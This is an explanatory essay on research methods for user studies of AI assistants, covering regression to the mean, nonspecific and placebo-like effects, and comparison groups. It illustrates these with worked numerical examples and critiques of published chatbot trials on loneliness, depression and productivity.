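# Nonspecific effects and regression to the mean in user studies of AI assistants

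## What a measured change in users can consist of

Researchers studying how AI assistants affect users usually measure an outcome before and after a period of use, such as loneliness, exam results, agreement with a political claim, speed at work or emotional dependence on the assistant. The difference between the two measurements is hard to explain because scores also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the assistant. Some of the change would have happened without any chatbot. Some comes from joining a study, getting attention, hoping to feel better, or talking to anything that answers. Medical researchers had the same problem when studying pills and psychotherapy, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

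In *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 176 South Korean students to chat at least three times a week with Luda Lee, a chatbot with the persona of a 22-year-old student. Over four weeks, average loneliness fell from 27.97 to 26.39 on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire. Every participant had the chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show how scores would have changed without it. Kim and colleagues list the missing control group among their limitations, but they still conclude that using the chatbot "significantly reduced loneliness". Their figures show only that loneliness fell during a month in which the students used it.

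### What the fall can contain

A loneliness score reflects both a person's usual level of loneliness and the mood and chance events of the day. If researchers recruit people because they score high, many will have been measured on an unusually bad day and will tend to score nearer their usual level next time, even if nothing in their lives has changed. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of people selected for an extreme score to score closer to the average when measured again.

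Loneliness can also ease as people's lives change. A student who has just moved to a new city makes friends, and someone gets over a breakup. This matters more because of when people join studies. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* points out that patients often seek help when their symptoms are at their worst, which is also when they are most likely to enter a trial. Improvement then follows recruitment whether or not the treatment works.

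The questionnaire can also change the score. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes "initial elevation", in which people report more of a feeling at the start of a study than later, for no apparent reason. It also describes an experiment in which people who repeatedly answered questions about anxiety developed a higher threshold for calling themselves anxious. Either process can lower the scores of people whose feelings haven't changed. The evidence on initial elevation conflicts, however, and the paper mostly concerns studies that question people many times, often several times a day, so the distortion may be small in a study with two or three questionnaires.

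Taking part also brings attention and routine. Participants get reminders, somebody asks how they are, and they set aside a fixed part of the day for themselves. They also bring expectancy, meaning their beliefs about what the assistant will do for them and the effect of those beliefs on the result. A hopeful person may really feel better, or may feel no different but still report an improvement because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find. The cues that allow such guesses are called demand characteristics. *Treatment expectations but not preference affect outcome*, a report on a pain trial, gives "Do you feel better?" as an example of a question whose answers demand characteristics might bias.

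A measured change can also include the effect of having a conversation of any kind. Putting a worry into words and getting a reply may help, whoever or whatever replies. The last component is the effect of the assistant's own behaviour, which includes the advice it gives, how much it flatters, and the therapeutic method its designers built into it.

Regression to the mean and the natural course would have occurred without the study, so they are not effects of it. A nonspecific effect is a change caused by taking part, being attended to, expecting help or conversing, rather than by the feature of the assistant that the study's claim is about. A model-specific effect is a change caused by the particular behaviour of the assistant under test. Medical authors sometimes define these categories differently. Saueressig, Pedder and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual effects*, reserve "non-specific"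 for influences such as the natural course, regression to the mean and the effect of being observed, and call the influence of expectations and setting "contextual".

### Arms, baselines and effect sizes

To separate these parts, researchers need to compare the assistant's users with people who went through the same weeks without it, or with something else in its place. They assign people to these groups by chance, which is called randomisation. Each group is an arm of the trial, and the measurement taken before anyone uses the assistant is the baseline. In a large trial, randomisation makes the arms alike on average, so they contain similar shares of people having a bad day. People in every arm also live through the same exams and holidays. If the arms' scores differ at the end, the likely cause is whatever the arms did differently.

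Loneliness scales differ in length and scoring, so researchers often convert results into an effect size, written d or g. This is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. A d of 0.5 means the averages differ by half a standard deviation.

The letter d is also used for a different quantity, the change in one group from before to after. *Popular Online Content as a Treatment-as-Usual Control* (Kaveladze, Schueller and Mohr, 2026) reports both. In one of its trials, 431 American adults, selected for loneliness, spent 10 to 20 minutes on one of three online programs: an evidence-based exercise for loneliness, a library of popular videos and articles, or a control exercise that encouraged them to share their feelings with people close to them. Eight weeks later, loneliness had fallen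 by 6.06 points on a scale from 20 to 80, a d of 0.53. No difference between the programs exceeded a d of 0.12. Someone who saw only the results for the evidence-based exercise could easily have credited it with the whole fall. The trial had no group that did nothing, so we can't tell how much of the fall the three programs caused and how much would have happened anyway.

### Specific to which claim

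Whether an ingredient of a treatment is specific depends on the theory used to explain the treatment. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum divided a treatment's features into characteristic ones, which are responsible for the cure according to that theory, and incidental ones. *Psychotherapy and Placebos* gives the example of amoxicillin, where the antibiotic formula is characteristic and the pill's colour, bulking agent and price are incidental.

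In chatbot studies, the line between the active ingredient and the background often shifts with the claim being tested. If the claim is that talking to a chatbot relieves loneliness, conversation is the active ingredient, and the comparison group should do something other than converse. The comparison group needs conversation too if the claim is about one chatbot's therapeutic method, because conversation is then part of the background.

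Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, tested both kinds of claim, with depression as one of the outcomes. They divided 147 adults among ChatMind, an app built around solution-focused therapy, ordinary ChatGPT, and a group that only filled in questionnaires. After three weeks, scores on a standard depression questionnaire had fallen more in both chatbot groups than in the questionnaire-only group (d = 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT). The difference between the two chatbots was 0.03. The trial therefore gives some support to the claim that talking to a chatbot lowers depression scores, but none to the claim that ChatMind's method does. It was a small pilot with heavy dropout, and its margin of error is wide enough to allow a moderate advantage for either chatbot.

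### Taking an invented trial apart

The following example uses invented numbers. Researchers running a four-arm study recruit people who score high on a loneliness scale that runs from 0 to 100 and has a standard deviation of 10, then measure them again after a month.

| Arm | What participants do | Average fall | Added to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Fill in the questionnaires | 4.6 | – |
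| Matched activity | Play a daily word game | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Sham chat | Talk to a similar chatbot that lacks the ingredient under test | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| Assistant | Talk to the assistant under test | 8.0 | 1.0 |

The 4.6-point fall in the untreated arm combines regression to the mean, the natural course and the effects of repeated measurement. Selecting people for high scores could produce a fall of that size by itself. The attention and routine of a daily word game add 1.0 point here, conversation of any kind adds another 1.4, and the assistant's own behaviour adds the last 1.0. The word game is modelled on *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), whose participants either chatted with the companion chatbot Replika for 21 days or played Wordle and similar puzzles.

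Without a comparison group, researchers would have measured only the bottom row, a fall of 8 points (d = 0.8). They would have attributed all of it to the assistant, although the assistant's own behaviour added 1 point (d = 0.1). If the claim is only that chatbots help lonely people, the fair figure is the 2.4 points by which scores fell further with the assistant than with the word game.

The untreated share will not always be this large. Kuta and colleagues did not select people for high depression scores, and depression in their questionnaire-only arm rose by 0.64 points, a change well within what chance could produce.

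In *Placebo Effect in the Treatment of Depression and Anxiety*, Kirsch describes how he and Guy Sapirstein did the same subtraction with real data on antidepressants. They compared how much patients improved on a drug, on a placebo and with no treatment. Untreated patients showed 25% of the improvement seen on the drug, and patients on placebo showed 75%. That leaves 50% for the placebo effect and 25% for the drug itself. The split is rough because the untreated patients came from psychotherapy studies, not the drug trials, so randomisation had not made them comparable with the others.

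### Two assumptions behind the subtraction

Nikolakopoulou, Chaimani and colleagues (2023), in *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?*, write the reasoning out in symbols. Let f be the change that occurs without treatment (they include the effect of being observed), π the placebo effect and μ the effect of the treatment itself. Leaving chance aside, the three arms of a drug trial then show

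- untreated: f
- placebo: f + π
- treatment: f + π + μ

Treatment minus placebo leaves μ, and placebo minus untreated leaves π. The invented trial has one more layer and works the same way.

The subtraction assumes, first, that the parts add up, so that hope brings the same benefit whether or not the treatment is also working. Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014), in *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, tested this by giving 46 healthy volunteers painful injections of salt water into a jaw muscle. They varied separately whether they added the anaesthetic lidocaine and whether the volunteer expected a painkiller. Expectation alone reduced the area under the curve of pain over time by 1,626 units, and secretly given lidocaine reduced it by 4,653. These sum to 6,279, but openly given lidocaine reduced it by only 5,455. An ordinary trial would have subtracted the placebo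 result from 5,455 and put the drug's effect at 3,829, nearly a fifth too low.

The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and jaw pain is very different from loneliness. But one possible reason for the result is that pain cannot fall below zero, which is also true of a loneliness score. Saueressig and colleagues recommend keeping the additive model unless there is real evidence against it and the error from using it would undermine the analysis. That is a sensible default, as long as readers don't treat the 1.0 in the bottom row as exact.

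The other assumption is that the groups have equal expectations, and in chatbot studies it is the less likely of the two to hold. A drug trial can use identical pills so that participants don't know which treatment they are getting. But people who spend a month on word games know that they have no chatbot, and people in a sham chat may notice that theirs is dull. Suppose that the sham chat in the invented trial disappointed its users, and that their lower expectations reduced their improvement by 0.6 points. Then expectancy accounts for 0.6 of the last point credited to the assistant, and the assistant's own behaviour added 0.4.

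Different expectations do not always lead to different outcomes. In Kaveladze and colleagues' loneliness trial, participants rated the evidence-based exercise as more credible and promising than the control exercise (d of about 0.3), but loneliness fell no further with it than with the control. However, a planning error left the trial too small to detect modest differences reliably.

### Harms that are not harms, and harms that do not show

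Everything on the list can also make a score worse. The students in Kim and colleagues' study became less lonely over four weeks, but their positive feelings also declined, from 29.93 to 28.86. The paper's conclusion attributes the drop in loneliness to the chatbot and leaves out the drop in positive feelings, though the design gives the same grounds for attributing both to the chatbot.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, found a similar pair of changes in a much larger trial. They had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks, and randomised them among text and voice versions and among topics of conversation. Across the arms, people became less lonely and also spent less time with other people. Because every arm used a chatbot, the trial can't establish whether ChatGPT caused either change,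 and Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the change of season could account for both. The randomisation supports only comparisons between voice and text, or between topics.

Selection can also create the appearance of harm. If researchers enrol only people who score very low on dependence on AI, average dependence will tend to rise by the second measurement, even if the assistant has no effect. Improvement from other causes can also hide real harm. If the assistant in the invented trial made people 2 points lonelier than the sham chat did, its users would still end the month 5 points less lonely than they began, and researchers without a comparison group would count it as a success.

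### What editors now ask for

In the July 2026 *JMIR Mental Health* editorial "Digital Mental Health Research Priorities", Birk, Kochhar and colleagues describe the studies the journal wants to receive. They ask for comparators that control for structure, attention, credibility, expectancy and the sense of receiving a plausible intervention, and add that researchers should isolate the active ingredient they claim to test. They cite findings by Kaveladze and colleagues and by Kuta and colleagues as data on the nonspecific effects of engaging with digital tools.

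The editorial also cites a meta-analysis pooling 39 chatbot trials, in which the average effect on depression and anxiety was a g of 0.28 to 0.31. The invented assistant beats the untreated arm by 3.4 points, a d of 0.34, so it would look like a typical chatbot even though its own behaviour would account for less than a third of that advantage.

A badly chosen comparator can make a chatbot's effect look larger or smaller than it is. Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, plan to review the comparison groups in this field and have not yet reported results. They object that trials often compare an engaging chatbot with something like minimal educational material, which can inflate the apparent benefit. They also warn that a control containing some of the active ingredient can hide a real effect.

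## Regression to the mean: how it arises and how large it is

Loneliness scores in the untreated arm of the invented trial fell by 4.6 points in a month. That figure comes from a formula in which each score is the person's usual level, fixed for the length of the study, plus a temporary fluctuation.

Suppose a study admits anyone who scores above 50 on a questionnaire where higher scores are worse. A woman whose usual score is 46 answers it after a quarrel, scores 52 and gets in. A man whose usual score is 54 answers it after a good weekend, scores 48 and doesn't. Most people's usual scores are below 50, so bad days push more people above 50 than good days push below it. The people who get in are therefore, on average, having a worse day than usual. A month later, they are as likely to be having a better day than usual as a worse one, so their average score falls.

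In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton observed that the children of unusually tall parents were also tall, but on average less tall than their parents. He called this pattern "regression", from a Latin root meaning "going back" (Bland and Altman, 1994, *Regression towards the mean*).

### The size of the fall

For people who score above a cut-off c, the expected fall is

expected fall = SD × (1 − r) × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), with z = (c − mean) / SD

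The mean and SD (standard deviation) describe the whole population from which the study recruits, including the people it turns away. The symbol z is the distance from the mean to the cut-off, in standard deviations. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of the population above it. Dividing the first by the second gives the distance, in standard deviations, between the population's average and the average of the people who get in. The test-retest correlation r measures how closely two measurements of the same people agree when nothing has been done to them in between. At the next measurement, a fraction r of the selected group's distance from the population average remains, and the other 1 − r disappears.

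In the invented trial the mean is 40, the SD 10, the correlation 0.7 and the cut-off 50, so z is 1. The normal curve's height at that point is 0.242 and the share of people above it is 0.159. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.525, the number of SDs by which the people admitted exceed the mean on average. Their average score is therefore 55.3, which is 15.3 points above the mean. At the next measurement their average is only 70% as far above the mean, at 50.7, a fall of 4.6 points.

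The fall depends heavily on both the cut-off and the correlation:

| Test-retest correlation | Cut-off 40 | Cut-off 50 | Cut-off 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 11.9 |

Noisier questionnaires have lower correlations and so produce more regression, as Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson also note in *Regression to the mean* (2005). The formula works in the other direction for scales on which a low score is bad. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Computing the regression to the mean effect?* gives code for an example in which researchers select only people scoring 40 or less from a population with a mean of 60 and an SD of 15. With a correlation of 0.7, that group should improve by 8.1 points without any help.

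An older version of the formula is still in the literature. In *How much of the placebo 'effect' is really statistical regression?*, McDonald, Mazzuca and McCabe (1983) multiplied 1 − r by the distance from the mean to the cut-off, which in the invented trial gives 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 points. Senn (1988) corrected the article in a letter of the same title, pointing out that this is the expected fall for people who score exactly at the cut-off. Nearly everyone in the study scored higher than that, and the expected fall increases with the score.

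The size of the expected fall also depends on which mean is used. People regress towards the average of the population they came from, and those who answer an advertisement about loneliness are probably lonelier than the public. If volunteers average 48 instead of 40, a cut-off of 50 excludes far fewer of them and the expected fall is only 2.8 points. Researchers who use a national average can therefore attribute too much of the fall to regression.

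Dividing a fall of 4.6 points by the population's SD of 10 gives a d of 0.46, not far below the 0.53 that Kaveladze and colleagues recorded in people selected for loneliness. But many researchers divide by the baseline SD of their own participants, which is only about 4.5 in this example because selection leaves a narrow range of high scores. The same fall then gives a d of about 1.0, which most readers would take as evidence of a very effective treatment.

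### Signing up at a low moment

Regression to the mean can also occur in a study with no entry threshold, since people often join when they feel at their worst. Some trials specifically recruit people with a current problem, as the trials comparing the chatbots MYLO and ELIZA did.

Some evidence suggests that people turn to chatbots when things are going badly. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries, found that people who felt less socially connected later increased their use of social chatbots. Heavier use also predicted more loneliness later, but on a different measure, a single question about emotional isolation. The study followed changes over months, so it can't show how people feel in the hour when they open the app.

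The formula cannot be used here because there is no cut-off to put into it. The fall depends on how far people are from their usual level when they enrol. In the invented trial, a correlation of 0.7 implies that the temporary fluctuations have an SD of about 5.5 points. If people typically enrolled on days when they were one such SD worse than usual, the average would later fall by about 5.5 points.

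Hamre, Glockmann and colleagues (2008), in *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies*, tried to estimate the effect of this kind of self-selection among patients with chronic illnesses who were starting anthroposophic treatments, a form of alternative medicine. At enrolment, the study recorded how severe the illness was and how severe it had been three months earlier for 107 of the patients. On a scale from 0 to 10, they were 0.43 points worse at enrolment. In the main sample, severity fell by 2.97 points over the following six months, so regression from self-selection might account for about a seventh of the improvement.

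That is a modest share, and Hamre and colleagues consider it an upper limit because some patients had probably got worse permanently. However, the earlier score was a judgement made in hindsight. Chronic illness is also steadier than mood, so I would expect a larger share in a study of people who download an app the week after a breakup.

### Measuring more than once

Researchers can shrink the fall by measuring people twice and admitting those whose average score is above 50, because averaging cancels out part of each person's fluctuation. In the invented trial, the total variance (the SD squared) is 100, of which 70 comes from differences in usual level and 30 from fluctuation. Averaging two scores halves the 30 to 15, which leaves a total variance of 85 and an SD of √85, or 9.2. The cut-off is then 1.08 SDs above the mean, and the expected fall is about 2.6 points instead of 4.6.

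Researchers can also use one questionnaire only for screening, then take a fresh baseline before anyone uses the assistant. The people admitted average 55.3 at screening, 50.7 at the fresh baseline, and 50.7 at the end of the study. The regression happens before the fresh baseline, so it isn't counted as change during the study.

Both calculations assume that a bad day does not help predict the next day. Senn objected that measurements taken close together are usually more alike than measurements taken far apart. A fresh baseline removes regression only if the screening score correlates equally with the baseline and with the final score, and he doubted that this was a reasonable expectation for measurements spread over time.

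Suppose a bad spell lasts a week or two, so that scores a few days apart correlate at 0.9 and scores a month apart correlate at 0.7. A fresh baseline taken a few days after screening then averages 53.7, because most people are still in their bad spell. By the end of the month their average is 50.7, so about 3 points of regression remain. Averaging two scores from the same few days leaves a larger fall of 4.0 points.

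*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a persuasion study, shows how much the interval between measurements can matter. Among control participants whose first ratings were above the middle of the scale, ratings had not changed significantly after five minutes but had fallen at a follow-up more than two weeks later, as regression would predict. The groups were small, and people can remember an answer they gave five minutes ago. Still, a second baseline taken that soon would have given the researchers almost no protection against regression.

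A fresh baseline is better if taken after a wait about as long as the study itself. The wait adds to the study's cost, and some volunteers will lose interest. Statistical corrections cost less, yet few researchers seem to use them. Bouka, Pagkalidou and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, found 66 methodological papers on regression to the mean, measurement error and related problems. They also examined 102 observational studies of changes in body weight and metabolic health, few of which dealt with such biases or explained their choice of model.

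### Healthy samples that seem to get worse

Studies of possible harm often exclude distressed people, for good ethical reasons. This reverses the direction of the regression. If researchers in the invented trial admit only people who score below 50, they keep 84% of the population, with an average score of 37.1. Some of the people they turn away are having an unusually bad day, so the people they keep are, on average, having a slightly better day than usual. At the next measurement their average should rise by 0.9 points, and loneliness will seem to have increased.

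A rise of 0.9 on a scale with an SD of 10 is small, but with 1,000 participants it would be more than three standard errors from zero, and the researchers would report a highly significant increase in loneliness among users of the assistant. A stricter screen makes the rise larger, for example 2.4 points if the researchers admit only people who score below 40.

Skill and output behave in the same way. Even if a coding assistant has no effect, a company that gives it to last quarter's best performers should expect their output to fall the following quarter, and a company that starts with its weakest performers should expect a gain.

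How much regression to the mean matters depends on how the study screened people. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a stress-support chatbot that draws on data from a smart ring. The study excluded people who reported a mental health diagnosis or substantial distress, but set no cut-off on the stress questionnaire used as an outcome. Such a loose screen should raise later stress scores only slightly through regression to the mean, but stress fell in this study.

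### Mood at the start and end of a chat

Some researchers look for changes within existing conversations instead of recruiting participants. The same problem arises there, because a person's reason for opening a chat often determines how it begins. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, is one such analysis. Anthropic's software picked out 131,484 conversations, from roughly 4.5 million, in which people had come for emotional or personal reasons, such as advice, coaching, counselling or company. Where the user had written at least six messages, a language model rated the tone of the first three and the last three on a five-step scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive).

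Conversations with Claude typically ended slightly more positively than they began, which Anthropic took to suggest that Claude "doesn't reinforce or amplify negative patterns". Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that the most common result was no change and that large swings in either direction were uncommon.

According to a footnote in the main study, users may present a problem in their early messages and discuss it in more neutral language later. This shift could easily raise the score, because the language model was instructed to rate a text as neutral if it contained no clear sign of feeling. A user who begins by describing how miserable they are at work and ends by asking how to word an email to their manager can move from negative to neutral, a gain of half a point on the scale, whether or not they feel any better.

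In the logs, people's language seldom turned much darker during these conversations. The logs can't establish that Claude lifted anyone's mood, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it did. They are also weaker evidence against harm than they seem, because if conversations that open gloomily naturally become more positive, a chatbot could reduce that improvement and still leave the average change slightly positive.

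In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) assigned topics at random, so users did not choose how to open the conversation. Users' messages became more positive in tone during chats about negative topics, such as depression, and less positive during chats about positive topics, such as gratitude. Heffner and colleagues attribute the rise to users gradually matching the chatbot's more cheerful tone, which may well contribute but doesn't explain the decline on positive topics. A simpler explanation for both changes is that the opening question called for an extreme answer and later messages were less extreme.

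The experiment also had a comparison group that wrote journal entries on the same topics. People reported more happiness after chatting than after journaling, especially on negative topics. This comparison is much better evidence than a change within a chat. But people gave the rating after about five minutes of chat and only about one minute of journaling, so an unpleasant memory had longer to fade in the chatbot group, which could account for some of the advantage.

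Asking people how they feel is better than rating their language. In *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 19 adults rated their mood from 1 to 9 before and after each of 1,093 short sessions with an emotional-support chatbot. Mood rose by 0.53 points on average. It rose by 1.34 in sessions that began at 4 or below and fell by 0.11 in sessions that began at 7 or above.

Regression could easily produce the gap between low and high starts. It explains the overall rise less well, because more sessions began with a good mood than with a bad one. Something else probably lifted the average, such as telling the story, the chatbot's guidance or a wish to report progress. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that, with a single group, they could not separate the effect of the guidance from natural changes in emotion, the effect of disclosure itself or regression to the mean. They suggest unguided journaling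 as a comparison for future studies.

In some studies the procedure itself creates the low starting point. Shimgekar and colleagues asked participants to recall a recent stressful situation, write about it and rate their mood before chatting. Mood improved by the end of the chat with both the ring-informed chatbot and a version that remembered only earlier conversations, with no significant difference between the two. Participants gave their first rating during a dip in mood that the researchers had just caused, and most such dips pass within minutes. This isn't strictly regression to the mean, since nobody was selected for a low score.

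### Real recovery and the comparison group

A person's usual level improves in real recovery but not in regression to the mean. That difference matters a great deal to the person, but the assistant causes neither.

Repeated measurements can help distinguish regression to the mean from recovery. If fluctuations last only days, regression is over by the first follow-up and scores then level off. In the invented trial, the average would drop from 55.3 to 50.7 and stay there. Recovery keeps lowering scores as long as people's lives keep improving. The two are harder to distinguish when bad spells last for weeks, because a spell that ends halfway through the study looks just like a recovery.

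Hamre and colleagues separated regression to the mean from natural recovery by assuming that people who had been ill for at least a year would not recover unaided. They first counted patients with missing follow-ups as unchanged, which reduced the average improvement from 2.97 to 2.45 points. Limiting the analysis to patients who had been ill for at least a year reduced it to 2.30, and correcting for regression to the mean reduced it to 1.87. The remaining improvement could still include placebo effects, which their method does not address.

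A randomised comparison group removes both regression and recovery from the estimated effect, provided that researchers screen everyone in the same way before assigning them to arms. Researchers don't need to tell the two apart. In the invented trial, regression and recovery together should lower scores by 4.6 points in every arm, so they should not affect the difference between arms. Chance can still leave one arm with higher baseline scores, especially in a small trial. An arm that starts 2 points higher should regress by an extra 0.6 points, which researchers can correct for by adjusting the results for baseline scores.

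Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, show how much a comparison group can change the picture. They randomised 254 adults who had been through a breakup either to one session with a chatbot, usually about 20 minutes long, or to questionnaires alone. Among those who completed the follow-ups, distress fell as follows:

| Time since baseline | Chatbot | Questionnaires only | Difference |
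|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 9.23 | 3.68 | 5.55 |
| About a month | 9.84 | 7.26 | 2.58 |

By the one-month follow-up, the comparison group had improved nearly three-quarters as much as the people who had used the chatbot. Without that group, one conversation would have seemed to bring a large benefit that lasted for a month. The difference between the groups was still statistically significant, so the chatbot session did appear to speed up improvement, though about a third of participants had dropped out by the seventh day.

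We can't tell from the trial how much of the comparison group's improvement was regression. The breakups had happened almost 18 months earlier on average, so sudden healing in the first week seems unlikely for many participants. Regression or the effect of answering the questionnaire twice may explain more of that early improvement than healing does. The further improvement over the month looks more like recovery or slow fluctuations subsiding.

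The subtraction depends on assigning participants to the groups at random. Shimgekar and colleagues instead recruited their two groups with different flyers, one of which offered the chance to try a smart ring. Perceived stress fell by 14.2% in the group with the ring and by 3.6% in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because people drawn by a new gadget may have different usual levels of stress, and different reasons for signing up, from people drawn by a chatbot alone. The two groups' scores could then regress by different amounts.

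## Selection within a trial: who gains most, heavy users and dropouts

Random assignment makes whole arms of a trial comparable, but not the groups that researchers form within them. To learn more than the average effect, such as whether an assistant helps weak performers most or harms heavy users, researchers split participants by baseline score or amount of use, and they often leave out people who did not finish. These groups are not formed at random, so they can differ even if the assistant has no effect.

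### Who gains most

Suppose a company gives its staff two writing tasks without any AI, and scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.5. On the first task, the bottom half of the staff average 0.8 SDs below the mean. On the second, regression to the mean halves that distance, so the same people gain 0.4 SDs on average and the top half lose 0.4. If the company had introduced an assistant between the tasks, managers might easily have concluded that it helps weak writers and holds back good ones.

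If baseline and follow-up scores have equal SDs and correlate at r, the correlation between people's baseline and their change is −√((1 − r)/2). This is −0.5 when r is 0.5 and still −0.22 when r is 0.9. The correlation is negative because luck that raises the baseline score lowers the change by the same amount, which Bouka and colleagues call mathematical coupling.

An assistant may still help weaker workers most, for instance by supplying phrasing that stronger writers would have found on their own. Comparing the AI arm with the control arm can test this. Regression to the mean occurs in both arms, so if the assistant does help weaker workers most, the link between first and second scores should be weaker in the AI arm than in the control arm.

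Noy and Zhang (2023) made this comparison in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 453 professionals two writing tasks and offered about half of them ChatGPT for the second. Grades on the two tasks correlated at 0.49 in the control group and 0.25 in the ChatGPT group, which is good evidence of levelling. But these correlations imply that the bottom half would close 51% of their distance from the average without ChatGPT and 75% with it, so about two-thirds of the catching up needed no AI. The levelling is also in the quality of the documents, which may not reflect the writers' own skill if many of them handed in ChatGPT's text.

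Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied 758 management consultants. With AI, those who had scored below average on an initial task improved on their own scores by 43%, and those who had scored above average improved by 17%. Regression to the mean alone can't explain a gain in both halves, but it would raise the 43% and lower the 17%. Percentages exaggerate the contrast further because the weaker half started from lower scores. A fair test would compare each half with consultants who had similar initial scores but no AI.

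In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced gained most. The comparison group was agents still waiting for the tool. Comparing against them removes regression to the mean if researchers rank both groups by past performance in the same way and over the same period. The result for experience is easier to trust because length of service, unlike a performance score, doesn't fluctuate by luck.

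### The four-week trial of ChatGPT

The trial by Fang and colleagues, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, is the best-known source for the claim that heavy use of chatbots does harm. It combined three versions of ChatGPT with three kinds of conversation, making nine arms. Participants used text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice for which the model was instructed to express feelings openly. They talked about whatever they liked, an assigned personal topic such as what they were most grateful for, or an assigned impersonal topic such as how history shaped modern technology. They received $100 for completing the study.

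Loneliness fell by about 0.02 points a week on a scale from 1 to 4. Socialisation (contact with and support from family and friends) fell by about as much on a scale from 0 to 5. Over the four weeks, each fell by roughly a tenth of an SD. Emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (excessive or compulsive) use hardly changed. But the researchers took the baseline for these two outcomes after a week of chatting, so they would have missed any rise in the first few days.

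Participants could chat for longer than the required five minutes a day. Daily use averaged 5.3 minutes, and individual averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28. People who used ChatGPT more ended the study lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it than people who had started with similar scores but used it less.

Fang and colleagues' main regression table lists 981 observations but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, about what one would expect if every person had been counted five times. If so, the standard errors are too small by a factor of about 2.2. After correction, the associations with heavy use would still be statistically significant, but the 0.03 to 0.04 point lower loneliness of voice users compared with text users would not. Their separate model of all the weekly scores also shows no significant difference in loneliness between voice and text.

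The comparison of voice with text also adjusts for time spent chatting, which the assigned version affected. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Six minutes a day was ordinary with the engaging voice but high for text, so matching people on time compares unusually keen text users with more typical voice users. This could make text seem to cause more dependence than it does. Comparing whole arms without this adjustment would avoid the problem.

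One analysis in the trial resembles Noy and Zhang's. Initial dependence predicted final dependence less strongly with the engaging voice than with text, and Fang and colleagues interpret this as a benefit for people who were highly dependent at first. Comparing the arms is the right approach, but "initial" dependence was again measured after the first week. If the novelty of the engaging voice made people's answers that week less stable, the link would be weaker in that arm even without a lasting benefit.

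### Were heavy users different from the start?

Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, object that the trial did not randomise the amount of use. They think lonelier or more vulnerable people probably chose to chat longer, in which case loneliness would have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. As a partial remedy, they propose analysing change scores (final minus initial) instead of final scores adjusted for baseline, as Fang and colleagues did.

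Their example is an imaginary participant called Jonny, who starts with the highest possible loneliness score, 32, uses the chatbot heavily and ends at 22. They argue, mistakenly, that the regression would link Jonny's heavy use to his still-high final score and miss his improvement. Going by the trial's coefficients, someone who starts at 32 should end at about 30. Jonny ends far below that, so he would pull the estimate towards heavy use reducing loneliness. The remedy of replacing final scores with change scores alters the usage coefficient only if researchers also drop the baseline from the regression.

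The objection itself is still sound, because a questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly. Adjusting for a noisy baseline removes only part of the initial difference between heavy and light users. Suppose the chatbot has no effect and everyone's usual loneliness stays the same. Let k be the baseline's reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in usual loneliness, and let q be the correlation between use and usual loneliness. The regression then produces a false usage coefficient of

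q(1 − k) / (1 − kq²)

in SDs of true loneliness for each SD of use. With a perfectly reliable baseline, k is 1 and the false coefficient is zero. With k at 0.8 and q at 0.3, it is 0.065. Recruiting more people doesn't reduce it, and only makes it more likely to reach statistical significance.

Change scores would give the correct answer, zero, in this example, because people's usual loneliness cancels out in the subtraction. But people may instead use the chatbot more because of how they feel when the study begins, including any temporary low. Heavy users would then regress further than light users, and change scores would credit the chatbot with their improvement. Adjusting for baseline would be the correct method in that case. With the same reliability, and a correlation of 0.3 between use and whatever drives it, the two methods give these estimates of an effect that is really zero:

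| What leads people to use the chatbot more | Baseline adjustment | Change scores |
|---|---|---|
| Their usual loneliness | 0.065 | 0 |
| Their loneliness as measured at baseline | 0 | −0.067 |

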